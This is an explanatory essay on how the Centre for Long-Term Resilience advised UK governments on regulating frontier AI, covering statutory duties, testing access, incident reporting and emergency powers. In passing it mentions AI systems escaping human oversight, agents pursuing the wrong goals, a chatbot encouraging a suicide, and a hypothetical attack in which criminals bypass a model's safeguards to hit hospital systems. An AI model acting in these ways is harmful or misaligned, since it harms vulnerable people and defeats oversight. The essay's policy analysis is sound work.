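# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's advice on UK frontier AI regulation and legislation

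## CLTR's first objections to sector-by-sector AI regulation, 2022–2023

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a London think tank that works on extreme risks. Tom Whittaker of the law firm Burges Salmon describes it as independent in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. CLTR has advised the UK government on AI regulation since 2022, and Jess Whittlestone, its Head of AI Policy, wrote its first submission on the subject. CLTR accepts that existing regulators should govern most uses of AI, each in its own field. The government also calls this sector-based approach "context-specific". CLTR objects that the approach leaves a gap around frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them.

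Much of the argument has been about whether government should rely on companies' promises or on law. A voluntary commitment is a promise a company makes to government, such as to give officials access to a model before release, and no law enforces it. A statutory power comes from an Act of Parliament and can bind a company without its agreement. The powers CLTR has sought range from duties to share information to emergency powers. Ministers could use the emergency powers only in an acute crisis, to demand information from AI companies, direct them or restrict access to a model.

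UK policy usually moves towards such powers in stages. A department publishes a policy paper with its early thinking and invites comments. A white paper follows with firmer proposals and a consultation, and the government later publishes its response. If ministers want a new law, they introduce a bill, which becomes an Act once Parliament passes it and the monarch assents. An Act can also allow ministers to make detailed rules, called secondary legislation, without a further Act. Between 2022 and 2023, AI regulation got as far as the white paper.

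### The plan to rely on existing regulators

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport set out the plan in July 2022 in *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*. It proposed regulating the use of AI rather than the technology itself. Regulators would interpret six broad principles, which would have no statutory force, for their own sectors and try guidance and voluntary measures first. The department also wanted regulators to concentrate on real, identifiable risks rather than hypothetical ones, which would have excluded much of what worried people about frontier AI in 2022.

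The department acknowledged weaknesses in the existing patchwork of regulation. Firms found it hard to tell which laws applied to AI, and regulators' remits overlapped. Regulators' powers also varied. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can fine offenders, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of UK policy, trace the concerns about overlap and inconsistency to the government's 2021 AI strategy. The technology trade body techUK (2022) still welcomed the plan's emphasis on risk and on not duplicating existing rules.

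The white paper came out on 29 March 2023 from a new ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which led on AI policy until the Burnham government abolished it in 2026. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), ministers reduced the principles to five:

- AI systems should work safely and reliably, and withstand attack
- people should be able to find out how an organisation uses AI and, where it matters, how a system reaches its decisions
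- systems should treat people fairly and respect their legal rights
- it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its life
- people should be able to challenge a harmful decision

Regulators would apply these principles with their existing powers. Ministers expected to add a legal duty later, "when parliamentary time allows", requiring regulators to have due regard to the principles. The duty would have been light, because a regulator would only have to show that it had considered each principle and could then conclude that its sector needed no action. Ministers also said they would drop the plan for a duty if monitoring showed that the framework worked without it.

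The other new element was a set of central functions inside government. Officials would keep a risk register for the whole economy, scan for new developments, look for gaps between regulators and check whether the framework was working. Ministers now included low-probability, high-impact risks, among them existential risks from artificial general intelligence. The officials would advise and coordinate but could not give orders to companies, and there would be no new AI regulator.

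### Agreement, with four reservations

CLTR's first submission responded to the 2022 policy paper, whose call for views closed that September, before ChatGPT was released. In *Response to "Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI"*, Whittlestone agreed with the policy paper's starting point, writing that the risks of an AI system often depend heavily on where people use it, that the UK's regulators are a strength worth drawing on, and that a context-based approach puts fewer barriers in the way of useful products.

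She then named four challenges. Regulators in different sectors would meet the same problems and need to share information and act consistently. They would need training and outside expertise, since AI questions are hard even within one sector. Some harms would fall outside every regulator's remit, such as those from using AI in dual-use scientific research, which can serve both good and harmful ends. Finally, the regime would have to adapt to rapid progress and to increasingly general-purpose systems.

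The government had already admitted the problems Whittlestone raised about coherence, expertise and gaps, but the point about general-purpose systems went further. The department's 2022 policy paper described a hypothetical start-up that builds a customer-service product on a large language model and hopes to expand into legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. The paper proposed clear, coordinated guidance for the start-up but gave no role to the company that made the underlying model.

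Whittlestone thought several bodies with clear mandates might do better than one, and she did not ask for a new regulator. Her main practical request was for a central body, such as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation or the Office for AI, to invest in infrastructure to monitor "AI inputs and progress". The inputs include computing power, data and skilled people. Monitoring them gives government a chance to see a jump in capability coming before products based on it reach hospitals and banks. She also wanted the coming white paper to address the problems foundation models might cause for a context-based approach. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on vast quantities of data and that others can adapt to many tasks.

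The white paper contained a section on foundation models, a horizon-scanning function and a suggestion that government might track the computing power used in training. These closely matched CLTR's advice, but the match is poor evidence of CLTR's influence, because more than 130 organisations and individuals had responded to the policy paper and the UK government attributed the stronger central functions to feedback in general.

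### From watching AI progress to setting standards for developers

*Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, CLTR's response to the white paper, first welcomed ministers' commitment to accountability across the whole life of an AI system and their recognition that foundation models might need different treatment from products for a single sector. CLTR then warned that, only months after publication, parts of the white paper were at risk of becoming outdated. Concern about society-wide risks had grown, the government had promised to lead the world on AI safety, and companies had redoubled their investment, with Google merging its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. CLTR had warned of this in 2022 and said that events had moved faster than even it expected. Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation, also told the government in its response that events had already overtaken the white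 paper. In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* made 18 recommendations for strengthening the framework.

The core of CLTR's submission was a map of where risks begin, so that policymakers could see where to intervene. It had four categories:

- **Model development.** Dangerous capabilities may emerge in training and could allow a model to adopt goals that its user did not specify. In the extreme case this leads to loss of control, in which a system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop it.
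- **Proliferation.** If a capable model is widely accessible without safeguards, malicious people can misuse it.
- **Deployment.** Careless use in high-stakes settings could cause catastrophic accidents or damage critical infrastructure.
- **Wider societal impacts.** Widespread adoption could, over time, displace workers, raise geopolitical tension and erode democratic institutions.

Comparing the map with the white paper shows that the sector-by-sector approach suits deployment well, because a hospital or power company already has a regulator that knows its field. The approach does not fit development and proliferation, which happen before an AI model belongs to any sector.

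CLTR wanted regulation to give government visibility of how companies build and use AI, turn that understanding into best practice, and then reward or enforce good behaviour. It called for technical standards and guidelines "required of all foundation model developers, deployers, and users", which it considered necessary immediately. For frontier models, it asked the government to start preparing for regulation. It proposed a voluntary pilot in which leading laboratories would share information with government, mainly about their use of computing power and about evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. It also endorsed the central risk function and advised ministers to run it on the "three lines of defence" model from corporate risk management, in which one group manages a risk day to day, a second oversees the first, and independent auditors check both.

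CLTR's second submission gave much of the work to the companies that build the models. In 2022, most of it had fallen to government and its regulators, who were to coordinate, train, look for gaps and monitor. CLTR also now said that foundation models needed standards immediately, having earlier suggested them as a topic for the white paper to consider. It was still cautious about compulsion at the frontier, where it asked for preparation and a voluntary scheme.

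CLTR developed the argument in August 2023 with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), including Whittlestone, regrouped the risks by three stages in an AI system's life: design, training and testing; immediate deployment and use; and longer-term spread through society. They argued that policy works best at the stage where a risk first arises, because a measure aimed at the source can be narrower and interfere less with useful innovation.

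Janjeva and colleagues gave the example of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned to be helpful, harmless and truthful, but which still gave detailed advice when a user asked how to commit a robbery. Researchers suspected that the tuning had included too few harmful requests, so the model had learned to be informative even when the information was dangerous. If they were right, the fault began in training, and a business that later adopted the model would acquire it too. Janjeva and colleagues also warned of models with abilities that nobody had predicted. This was a more alarming fault, but the evidence for it was thinner, and they noted that some researchers thought such surprises overstated.

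They kept CLTR's three policy goals and attached specific measures to them:

| Goal | Examples of measures |
|---|---|
| Visibility | Developers report a model's purpose, computing power, training data and test results, perhaps to a central register; government collects and analyses incidents |
| Best practice | Safety tests with expected results; checks before release and monitoring afterwards for frontier systems |
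| Incentives and enforcement | Funding for safety research; legal liability; registration and later licensing of developers |

The collection of incidents is an early form of the incident reporting that CLTR later pressed for, a system for telling government when an AI system has caused harm or nearly did. The briefing was tentative about licensing. A full regime could take many years to build, so Janjeva and colleagues suggested that government might start with a register of who was training the most sophisticated language models. They compared this with the registration of laboratories that handle dangerous biological or chemical materials. They judged the white paper's approach, sector-specific regulation, to be "a necessary but not sufficient condition" of trustworthy AI.

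### One flaw in a bank, a hospital and a school

A hypothetical case shows what "not sufficient" means. Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose language model that sometimes drops the word "not" when it summarises long documents. A bank uses the model to summarise loan applications, a hospital buys a triage tool (which sorts patients by urgency) that another firm built on the model, and a school uses the model to summarise pupils' records. Soon the bank refuses sound borrowers, the triage tool misreads symptoms, and the school misjudges which children need help.

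The Financial Conduct Authority can require the bank to explain its lending decisions and improve its controls. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency can act against the firm that makes the hospital's triage tool, provided the tool counts as a medical device, and the Care Quality Commission can inspect the hospital. Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, can criticise the school for how it looks after its pupils. Each body's authority is tied to a field of activity, in these cases lending, medical devices, care and schooling. Training a general-purpose model belongs to none of those fields, so none of these regulators has authority over the developer.

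Some regulators work across sectors, and some UK law already applied to AI developers. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport noted in 2022 that data protection law covers the use of personal data to develop and train AI, so the ICO can act against a developer that misuses personal data in training. But a model could develop a habit of losing negatives even if its developer had fully complied with that law. Consumer law might help someone who bought an AI product directly, though ministers were unsure how well it would work. No regulator had the job of checking, before release, whether a general-purpose model was safe to build on.

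As a result, the bank adds a human check, the hospital withdraws the tool and the school goes back to reading the files, but nobody fixes the flaw in the model itself. A housing association using the same model does not hear about it. Government officials might spot the pattern through their central risk function and propose a remedy to ministers, but they could not order the developer to repair the model or to warn its other customers.

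The UK government did not dispute the problem. Its white paper said that large language models were unlikely to be "directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator", and that a defect in a foundation model could quickly affect every product adapted from it. Commercial pressure can help with faults that customers can see and care about. A large bank can demand a repair from its supplier, and a developer that wants to keep its customers will probably provide one. This pressure works much less well when the fault is a hidden ability that helps a criminal, because the victims are not customers and the buyer may have no complaint.

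### The government's case for waiting

Even if ministers accepted that there was a gap, they had good reasons not to legislate. The same technology can be trivial in one setting and dangerous in another. A chatbot that sorts queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one used in medical diagnosis. Even within critical infrastructure, a system that looks for superficial scratches on machinery poses little risk. A law aimed at the technology would burden harmless uses along with harmful ones. Specialist regulators can tell these uses apart, and a new AI regulator might well contradict those regulators. A witness made much the same case to a UK Parliament committee, arguing that the white paper's premises still held for large language models and that existing regulators might be best placed to design any new measures.

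Timing was another reason not to legislate yet, because researchers did not agree on how foundation models worked, what risks they posed or even what they could do. An Act drafted in early 2023 would have had to define the models it covered despite that disagreement, and a bad definition in statute is slow to correct. Ministers had considered a definition based on the computing power used in training, but saw that this could become a poorer guide to who had powerful models if open-source development spread. They also cited Sir Patrick Vallance's warning, in a review, that a rush to regulate would stifle innovation. Waiting would let them gather evidence, and Parliament could still pass a targeted law later.

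Putting legal duties in the wrong place could also do harm. The great majority of digital technology firms employ fewer than 50 people and cannot afford both lawyers and engineers. Delays in using AI are harmful too, most of all in healthcare. Ministers thought that making foundation model developers legally responsible for too much of what third parties did with their models would hamper innovation. In the example above, the firm that built the triage tool chose a general-purpose model for a medical job and could have tested it first.

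These arguments are strong against a general AI statute, which CLTR was not proposing, but weaker against rules for a few developers. Ministers themselves observed that relatively few organisations were developing foundation models, so duties on those organisations need not fall on a firm of 50 people. It is also not unfair to hold a developer responsible for a fault that was in the model before anyone adopted it. Under the white paper, even the duty on regulators, a far simpler measure, had to wait for parliamentary time, which makes it harder to rely on the assurance that Parliament could act later.

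Scientific uncertainty is a good reason to hold off on writing detailed safety rules, but not on collecting information. As Janjeva and colleagues pointed out, most of what government needed to know was inside the companies, which often had little incentive to share it. CLTR's information-sharing pilot was a modest response to that problem. Ministers had mentioned statutory reporting for models over a certain size, and had asked consultees whether measuring computing power could help govern foundation models. But they called specific regulatory action on those models "premature", while CLTR wanted standards for developers straight away.

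Later in 2023 the government hosted an international summit on AI safety and founded the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models but is not a regulator. Ritchie and colleagues observe that the government still refrained from regulating the development of frontier AI. The consultation page for *AI regulation* (2023) lists 409 responses to the white paper, and the government published its reply on 6 February 2024.

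## The February 2024 case for binding duties on frontier AI developers

In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, Rishi Sunak's government accepted much of what CLTR had argued since 2022. It kept sector-based regulation for the large majority of AI systems, but agreed that highly capable general-purpose systems fitted no single regulator's remit and that their developers largely escaped existing rules. Ministers had called specific action on foundation models premature ten months earlier, but now expected every country to eventually place binding requirements on these developers.

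The requirements would apply only to the few companies building the most powerful general-purpose models. Ministers proposed to identify them with thresholds that could change as the technology developed. An early threshold might combine the computing power used to train a model with the model's results in tests of risky capabilities. Computing power is a crude guide to danger, but a company can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Companies above the threshold might have to disclose facts about their training data or follow rules on risk management and corporate governance.

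Ministers were not ready to legislate. They argued that binding rules made too soon, even narrow ones, could fail to address the risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. In the meantime they would rely on voluntary commitments. Seven frontier companies had published safety policies before the 2023 summit, and leading developers had promised AISI priority access to their systems. Ministers admitted that companies were competing hard to release more capable models and that their commercial interests might not match the public's. They would still consider a law only if they concluded that:

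- existing measures were no longer adequate
- they had found targeted interventions that would reduce the risks
- they could not be confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks
- new duties would significantly reduce risk without unduly holding back innovation and competition

Ministers set no measure or date for any of these conditions, so people outside government would find it hard to show that the conditions had been met.

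The response also listed questions for ministers to work through with experts, including which risks a law should address, which models it should cover, what powers regulators would need and when it might be necessary to pause a model's development. Another question was whether some capabilities should trigger controls on open release, which means publishing a model for anyone to download. Ministers planned to consult experts over the summer and publish an update by the end of 2024, but they lost office in July to Labour, which had also promised binding rules.

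### CLTR's eight recommendations

CLTR replied in the week the government published its response. In *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*, Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson welcomed the commitment to binding requirements and a £10 million fund to build up regulators' skills. They criticised the government's pace, arguing that the US and the EU were acting faster, that AI was advancing quickly, and that the government had no clear target. They made eight recommendations.

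Three recommendations were about process. CLTR wanted a roadmap with deadlines and more specific conditions for legislating, including an explanation of how government would judge whether companies were keeping their voluntary commitments. The promised end-of-year update already met part of this request, but the conditions remained vague. CLTR also wanted to know who in government would be accountable for progress. It could not tell from outside how AISI and the new central AI risk function would inform policy, and it again suggested the "three lines" model.

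CLTR also asked ministers to decide which of their questions they had to answer before legislating, and what would count as a "good enough" answer. For example, a bill that only required companies to report large training runs would need a threshold, but Parliament could pass it without deciding when a developer should have to pause.

On scope, CLTR asked ministers to publish their thinking on thresholds early so outside experts could comment, and to plan how the thresholds would change. It also asked whether some narrow models, such as those in biotechnology, needed more scrutiny. A model that handles only biological data might fall outside any definition of "general-purpose" and still help someone do serious harm. Ministers, who were still gathering evidence, thought existing regulators were more likely to cover narrow systems. Ritchie and colleagues later proposed separate defensive measures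 against risks from AI-enabled biological design tools.

CLTR's most substantial requests concerned what developers should have to do. It wanted government to lead in defining best practice, including how companies assign responsibility for safety internally, rather than ask companies for the answers, as it thought the UK tended to do. It wanted an authoritative government view by the next summit in France, and a commitment to turn that view into legal requirements.

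CLTR wanted faster action on reporting and access. Companies would have to report training runs above a threshold, give regular updates on how they assess risk, and allow more outside scrutiny of their models. AISI would have a statutory right of access. Only months earlier, in its response to the white paper, CLTR had proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing much of this information.

CLTR advised ministers not to leave every measure to a comprehensive AI bill, and said they could consider existing law or secondary legislation where the need was already clear. Its model was the United States, where President Biden's administration had used an existing defence law to require companies to report. That precedent proved fragile, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In the UK, secondary legislation needs an existing Act to authorise it, and Whittlestone and colleagues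 did not name a suitable one.

### Whether uncertainty is a reason to wait

CLTR mainly argued that the government could start work on a law before knowing everything it should contain. "There will never be a perfect time to act," Whittlestone and colleagues wrote. CLTR and the government agreed that binding rules would come eventually, so the argument was about what the government would gain and lose by waiting.

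The main loss from waiting is time. CLTR expected the legislative process to take several years even if it began at once. If models improve noticeably every few months, a government that starts drafting only when a danger is obvious will have its law years too late. This is the strongest part of CLTR's case, and the government did not really answer it in its response.

The value of waiting to legislate depends on whether it reduces uncertainty about the risks. Ministers expected understanding of the risks to mature, while CLTR expected information to stay incomplete. There was reason to think some of it would improve soon. AISI was about three months old and had only just begun testing, and a year of results might show which capabilities were dangerous and which safeguards worked. A law written before then could require the wrong tests. But AISI could gather that evidence only if companies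 gave it access, so the need to learn more is a good reason to delay detailed safety standards but not to delay a duty to give access.

CLTR also had to assume that starting on a bill would commit the government to little. The sceptic has a stronger case here, because a bill takes up officials' and Parliament's time, ministers find it embarrassing to abandon one, and companies may change their investment plans as soon as they expect it. CLTR answered that not knowing what rules are coming also harms businesses. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper, argued that well-designed regulation can speed up adoption by increasing public trust. This supports CLTR's case, but the sceptic worries that a law drafted early will be badly designed.

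Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave a different reason for not legislating. She told a UK Parliament committee that the UK's institute could already evaluate models, whereas people in Brussels had told her that the EU's AI Office would not be fully functional for two to three years. Her comparison shows that a government can set up a testing body quickly without legislation, but not whether companies will hand over their models to it.

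CLTR also based its case for reporting and access duties on a "fairly clear consensus from experts" that mandatory requirements were necessary, but it cited no survey. The consultation offers an indirect check on this claim, although its respondents were not a panel of experts. According to the UK government, half of those who answered thought computing power was an inadequate basis for deciding which models to regulate, and some preferred to look at capabilities and uses. This counts against using computing power, the obvious trigger, to decide which training runs must be reported, but not against reporting itself. Respondents also thought that audits and evaluations would work well, and some wanted to make them compulsory. Ministers saw only an "emerging consensus on the need to explore" testing before release.

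Some of the experts who agreed with CLTR were not independent of it. Jess Whittlestone's profile page at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, lists her as an affiliate and includes the paper *Frontier AI Regulation* among her publications. Agreement among collaborators is weaker evidence than agreement among people with no such ties. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which was further from that group, had also called for robust domestic rules in 2023, but it wanted an expansive definition of safety that covered well-documented harms as well as "putative 'existential' risks". There was probably broad support for making developers disclose more, but CLTR's evidence does not show a consensus on which developers should do so or about which risks.

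### When a developer refuses a test

Suppose a Californian company is about to release a powerful new model. AISI asks for a month to test whether the model can help people carry out cyberattacks. The company declines because its own tests have found nothing alarming and a rival is about to launch.

The company may have agreed to the testing arrangements made at the 2023 summit. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as participants, along with ten countries and the EU. The participants envisaged government tests both before and after release. They do not appear to have published detailed terms, so it might be hard even to show that the company had broken its word.

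| Stage | Voluntary commitments | CLTR's proposed duties |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company decides whether to tell government about the model | The company must report a training run above the threshold |
| AISI's request | The company can decline | A refusal breaks the law |
| Before release | Ministers can persuade the company or criticise it publicly | Ministers can also enforce access, by whatever means the law provides |
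| AISI finds a danger | Government asks the company to fix it | The same, unless Parliament adds a power to stop the release |

Under the voluntary system, AISI could still test the model after its public release. That might be soon enough if the company runs the model on its own servers and can add safeguards later. It would be too late if the public can download the model, because the company cannot recall downloaded copies.

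CLTR's proposal would give AISI earlier access to models, but it would not by itself keep a dangerous model off the market. Whittlestone and colleagues did not specify a penalty for refusing access or say who would impose one, and AISI is not a regulator. They also did not ask for a power to block releases. In February 2024 a government spokesperson told the Financial Times, in remarks carried by China Daily, that where AISI found risks "we would expect them [developers] to take any relevant action ahead of launching". A duty to give access would not turn that expectation into a requirement. Ministers would, however, know about the risks and could warn hospitals and banks or prepare other measures.

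In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, relayed a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models with AISI before release and that only Google DeepMind had. AISI gave a more favourable account, saying that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies. The two accounts are compatible, since AISI did not claim to have tested every company's models. Publicity was about the only penalty available for refusing access. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the Commons science committee then asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused.

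Voluntary access has sometimes worked well. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to AISI, the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The law had no bearing on either decision.

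The best argument against a statutory duty is that a Californian company could respond by keeping its model out of Britain. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds warned in December 2026 that unilateral legislation could deprive the country of access to overseas technology, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported. Companies also dislike repeating tests for every government. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, complained in 2024 about having to jump through hoops in each jurisdiction. But a company is unlikely to give up British customers to avoid a few weeks of confidential testing. It might do so if testing meant a long delay or if it did not trust AISI to keep the model secure.

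### Whether the duties would protect large companies

CLTR itself raised another objection, that rules for frontier developers could make it harder for new companies to challenge them. Whittlestone and colleagues called the concern legitimate, above all for rules about how companies release models, and saw "no simple answer" to the conflict between preventing misuse and encouraging competition. One of their eight recommendations was that ministers explain how they would consult on the problem and work on it with the Competition and Markets Authority, which had found in 2023 that foundation models could help firms entrench their market power.

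The objection has little force against a duty to report training runs, because filling in a form costs almost nothing compared with training a frontier model, and a threshold would exempt small firms. Testing before release is a greater burden because it takes engineers' time and can delay a launch. Restrictions on open release could do real damage to competition, because they would remove the main advantage of a challenger that attracts users by giving its model away, without affecting an established company that sells access through its own servers. Thresholds are also awkward for growing companies, which cross them just as they become serious rivals and usually have fewer lawyers than the established firms.

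Leaving developers unregulated can hurt small companies too. The UK government described a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built the tool on a foreign company's model. The model was trained on biased employment data, and a rejected candidate brings a discrimination claim. The accountancy firm would commonly be liable and the supplier only sometimes, although neither trained the model. CLTR likewise warned that smaller companies could carry an undue burden if regulators had no power over the developers. A duty on developers could therefore help thousands of small firms that use AI, even if it burdened the few that hoped to build frontier models.

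Large companies could also gain by helping to write the rules. CLTR had signed a civil society statement, published in AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, which warned that treating a narrow section of the industry as the main experts could concentrate power further. Having government define best practice itself, as CLTR called for, would reduce that danger if officials had enough expertise of their own.

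### CLTR's adviser inside the department

Some of that expertise came from CLTR. Whittlestone and colleagues disclosed in an appendix that Whittlestone had been spending one day a week on secondment to DSIT for several months, advising particularly the teams working on AI regulation. CLTR had also made the case to senior policymakers for regulating frontier models and helped them with problems such as scope and open release. On 24 January 2024 CLTR and DSIT brought together academics and civil society experts to advise the Secretary of State on the updated approach. Senior people from the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and leading universities attended.

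The arrangement gave DSIT specialist help that it might have struggled to recruit full time, and it let CLTR see which problems were holding officials up. But CLTR's verdict on the policy had a lead author who was advising the people responsible for it. She had some reason to be generous to them, which matters when weighing CLTR's view that the government was heading in the right direction.

The closeness also makes CLTR's influence harder to judge. Ministers conceded a point that CLTR had pressed on them directly, but they attributed their work on foundation models to "repeated calls" from respondents to the consultation. The January meeting was only 13 days before publication, probably too late to change much. The appendix shows that CLTR had access to policymakers but does not identify anything they changed as a result.

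Other organisations also make part-time secondments of this kind. Laura Gilbert, who heads an AI programme at the Ellison Institute of Technology, has also advised the department for one day a week, according to OpenUK's *Dr Laura Gilbert*. Officials regard such ties as worth declaring. For example, one DSIT appointee listed a relative's secondment from GovAI to the department in a UK Government register of interests. CLTR declared its own tie in the same post that criticised the government for moving too slowly, published while Whittlestone was still on secondment.

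## Incident reporting and emergency powers for Labour's promised AI bill

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Peter Kyle, the new Secretary of State at DSIT, repeated the commitment that month. The King's Speech, which announces a government's legislative programme, also mentioned requirements for these companies, but the programme included no AI bill.

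Ministers then kept putting the bill off. It was due in March 2025, according to Chambers' *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel* (2025), and by that October the earliest likely date was the next King's Speech, perhaps in May 2026. The plan had also grown to cover AI companies' use of copyrighted material, so a dispute over copyright could now hold up safety rules for a few developers. In February 2024 CLTR had advised ministers not to leave every measure to one comprehensive bill.

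Ministers never introduced the bill for which CLTR designed its emergency powers. The House of Lords Library notes that the UK still has no legislation specific to AI. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one speaker complained that "wait and see" had led only to "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that work on compulsory testing before release had lapsed in Keir Starmer's last months as prime minister.

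### Incidents the government could not see

CLTR's work on emergencies began with the simpler problem that government often learned about AI failures from the news. In *AI incident reporting*, a 2024 CLTR report, Shaffer Shane argued that DSIT had no central, up-to-date picture of these failures. CLTR published the report just before the election, hoping the next government would act on it, according to Verdict's *New report calls for UK government to implement greater AI safety*.

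Shaffer Shane took aviation and medicine as his models. Authorities in both fields collect reports of failures and investigate them, so one airline's faulty valve can lead to repairs across every fleet that uses the part. He expected AI reports to be useful in a similar way. They would show regulators how AI was causing harm in practice, help officials coordinate when an incident was moving fast, and give AISI early signs of larger dangers. He listed four kinds of incident that DSIT was likely to miss:

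- failures in highly capable foundation models, such as discrimination or AI agents that pursue the wrong goals
- failures in government's own use of AI, which could wrongly stop someone's benefits, mark an exam incorrectly or contribute to a miscarriage of justice
- misuse, such as a disinformation campaign or an attempt to develop a biological weapon
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, which people may trust deeply (in 2023 an AI system encouraged a Belgian man to end his life)

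Some regulators already collected reports, but Shaffer Shane thought they were unlikely to pick up new kinds of harm from frontier AI. In the example of the model that drops the word "not", the bank's regulator and the hospital's might each receive a report, but neither would have reason to suspect a shared cause. An official with both reports in one database could notice that the two products used the same model and warn its other users.

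He recommended three immediate steps. The government should report incidents in its own public services, perhaps by extending the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish details of the algorithms they use. DSIT should ask regulators and outside experts where the worst gaps were. It should also build a team to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database.

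These were modest requests, and ministers could have met them without an Act. They also left a large gap. None of them required AI companies to report anything, so a company that caught a customer trying to design a pathogen could still keep it secret.

The report's best-known figure, more than 10,000 safety incidents since 2014, comes from news coverage. It shows that AI systems fail often, but it is a poor measure of risk because journalists report what is striking and cannot report what a company has hidden. That is a reason to collect better data, but deciding what counts as an incident is harder. If every wrong answer from a chatbot counts, officials will get more reports than they can handle, and if only deaths count, they will not learn about the near misses that make aviation reporting so useful. At least one investor, Ekaterina Almasque of the venture capital firm OpenOcean, was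 not worried about the burden. She said the proposal made sense because investors want certainty, according to Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank*.

### Powers for a crisis

By September 2025, CLTR wanted the government to be able to act on what it learned. *Preparing for AI security incidents*, also by Shaffer Shane, came out on 30 September, during Labour's annual conference. TIME reported that it contained 34 proposals CLTR hoped to see in the AI bill.

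CLTR organised them around four objectives, which Whittaker summarises. **Anticipation** means government has access to information about threats from frontier AI and can plan for them. **Prevention** means government and companies manage known risks in proportion to their size. **Preparation** means officials, leading AI companies and others regularly rehearse for an emergency. **Response** means government has strong legal powers to make companies act quickly once an acute incident has begun.

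CLTR's proposals for the bill included a duty on AI companies to report serious incidents, which would fill the gap described in the 2024 report. CLTR also proposed three emergency powers: to demand information, to direct companies and, if necessary, to restrict access to a model.

CLTR argued that the government lacked the powers it would need in a crisis and that companies' voluntary commitments were "imperfect and fragile". Shaffer Shane told TIME that laws 20 or 50 years old, which Parliament never intended for this technology, were probably not the best tools. He feared that when officials needed action within hours, they would pull levers that were "not really attached to anything".

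The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* is a good test of his argument because it is the UK's general law on emergencies. It defines an emergency to include an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, so an AI-enabled attack on hospitals could easily qualify. Ministers could then make very broad temporary regulations, provided the need was urgent and existing law was inadequate. In theory, they could probably use these to give orders to an AI company.

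In practice, officials would have to draft the regulations during the crisis, for an industry that the Act does not mention, and decide what to order without any prior right to the information they needed. Ministers did not use these powers even in the Covid-19 pandemic. They relied on public health law and a new Act, which Parliament passed in six days. That was quick enough for a pandemic, but it would be far too slow for an attack that ended overnight.

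Related rules do not apply to AI developers. Operators of essential services must report serious cyber incidents, but that duty falls on the victim of an attack, and the company whose model the attackers used may know about it first. The House of Lords Library points out that government guidance on AI tells regulators it is vital to be able to intervene in a system's operations and perhaps interrupt them. But the guidance does not give anyone the power to do so.

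CLTR also wanted a national AI Security Strategy, like the UK's Biological Security Strategy, to make someone accountable for the whole problem. It argued that the pandemic had shown the value of preparing for unlikely events with severe effects. Ministers could publish a strategy without waiting for Parliament, which made this one of the easiest proposals to accept. The comparison with biology works less well for emergency powers, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers and there is no equivalent way to stop a virus spreading.

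Shaffer Shane described the approach as a response to political reality. The EU's AI Act, which regulates models directly, had drawn opposition in Silicon Valley and Washington. He told TIME that emergency preparedness meant accepting that such interventions would not happen and that "more dangerous models" would be in wider use than anyone would ideally want. TIME summed this up as advice not to regulate the models themselves, which slightly overstates CLTR's position, since it still listed prevention among its objectives and wanted a legal duty to report. But its emphasis had clearly moved since February 2024, when its main requests concerned what developers should do before release.

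### One night in the hospital laboratories

Suppose a criminal group bypasses the safeguards of a model that a Californian company runs on its own servers. On a Friday evening, the group directs several hundred AI agents to break into the software that British hospital laboratories use to send blood-test results to wards. Without the results, surgeons have to cancel operations.

| Time | Without the powers | With CLTR's reporting duty and emergency powers |
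|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | The company notices suspicious activity and bans 40 accounts. It does not have to tell anyone in Britain | The company bans the accounts and reports a serious incident to government |
| 20:00 | The attackers return with new accounts. The first laboratory loses its system and calls for help | Officials have warned the hospitals, and several laboratories have disconnected the software |
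| 23:00 | Six laboratories are down. Officials suspect AI agents but do not know whose | Officials demand the account records and the method the attackers used |
| 02:00 | Officials ring several AI companies. The right one asks its lawyers whether it can share customers' data | Ministers direct the company to block the method and stop new customers from running agents |
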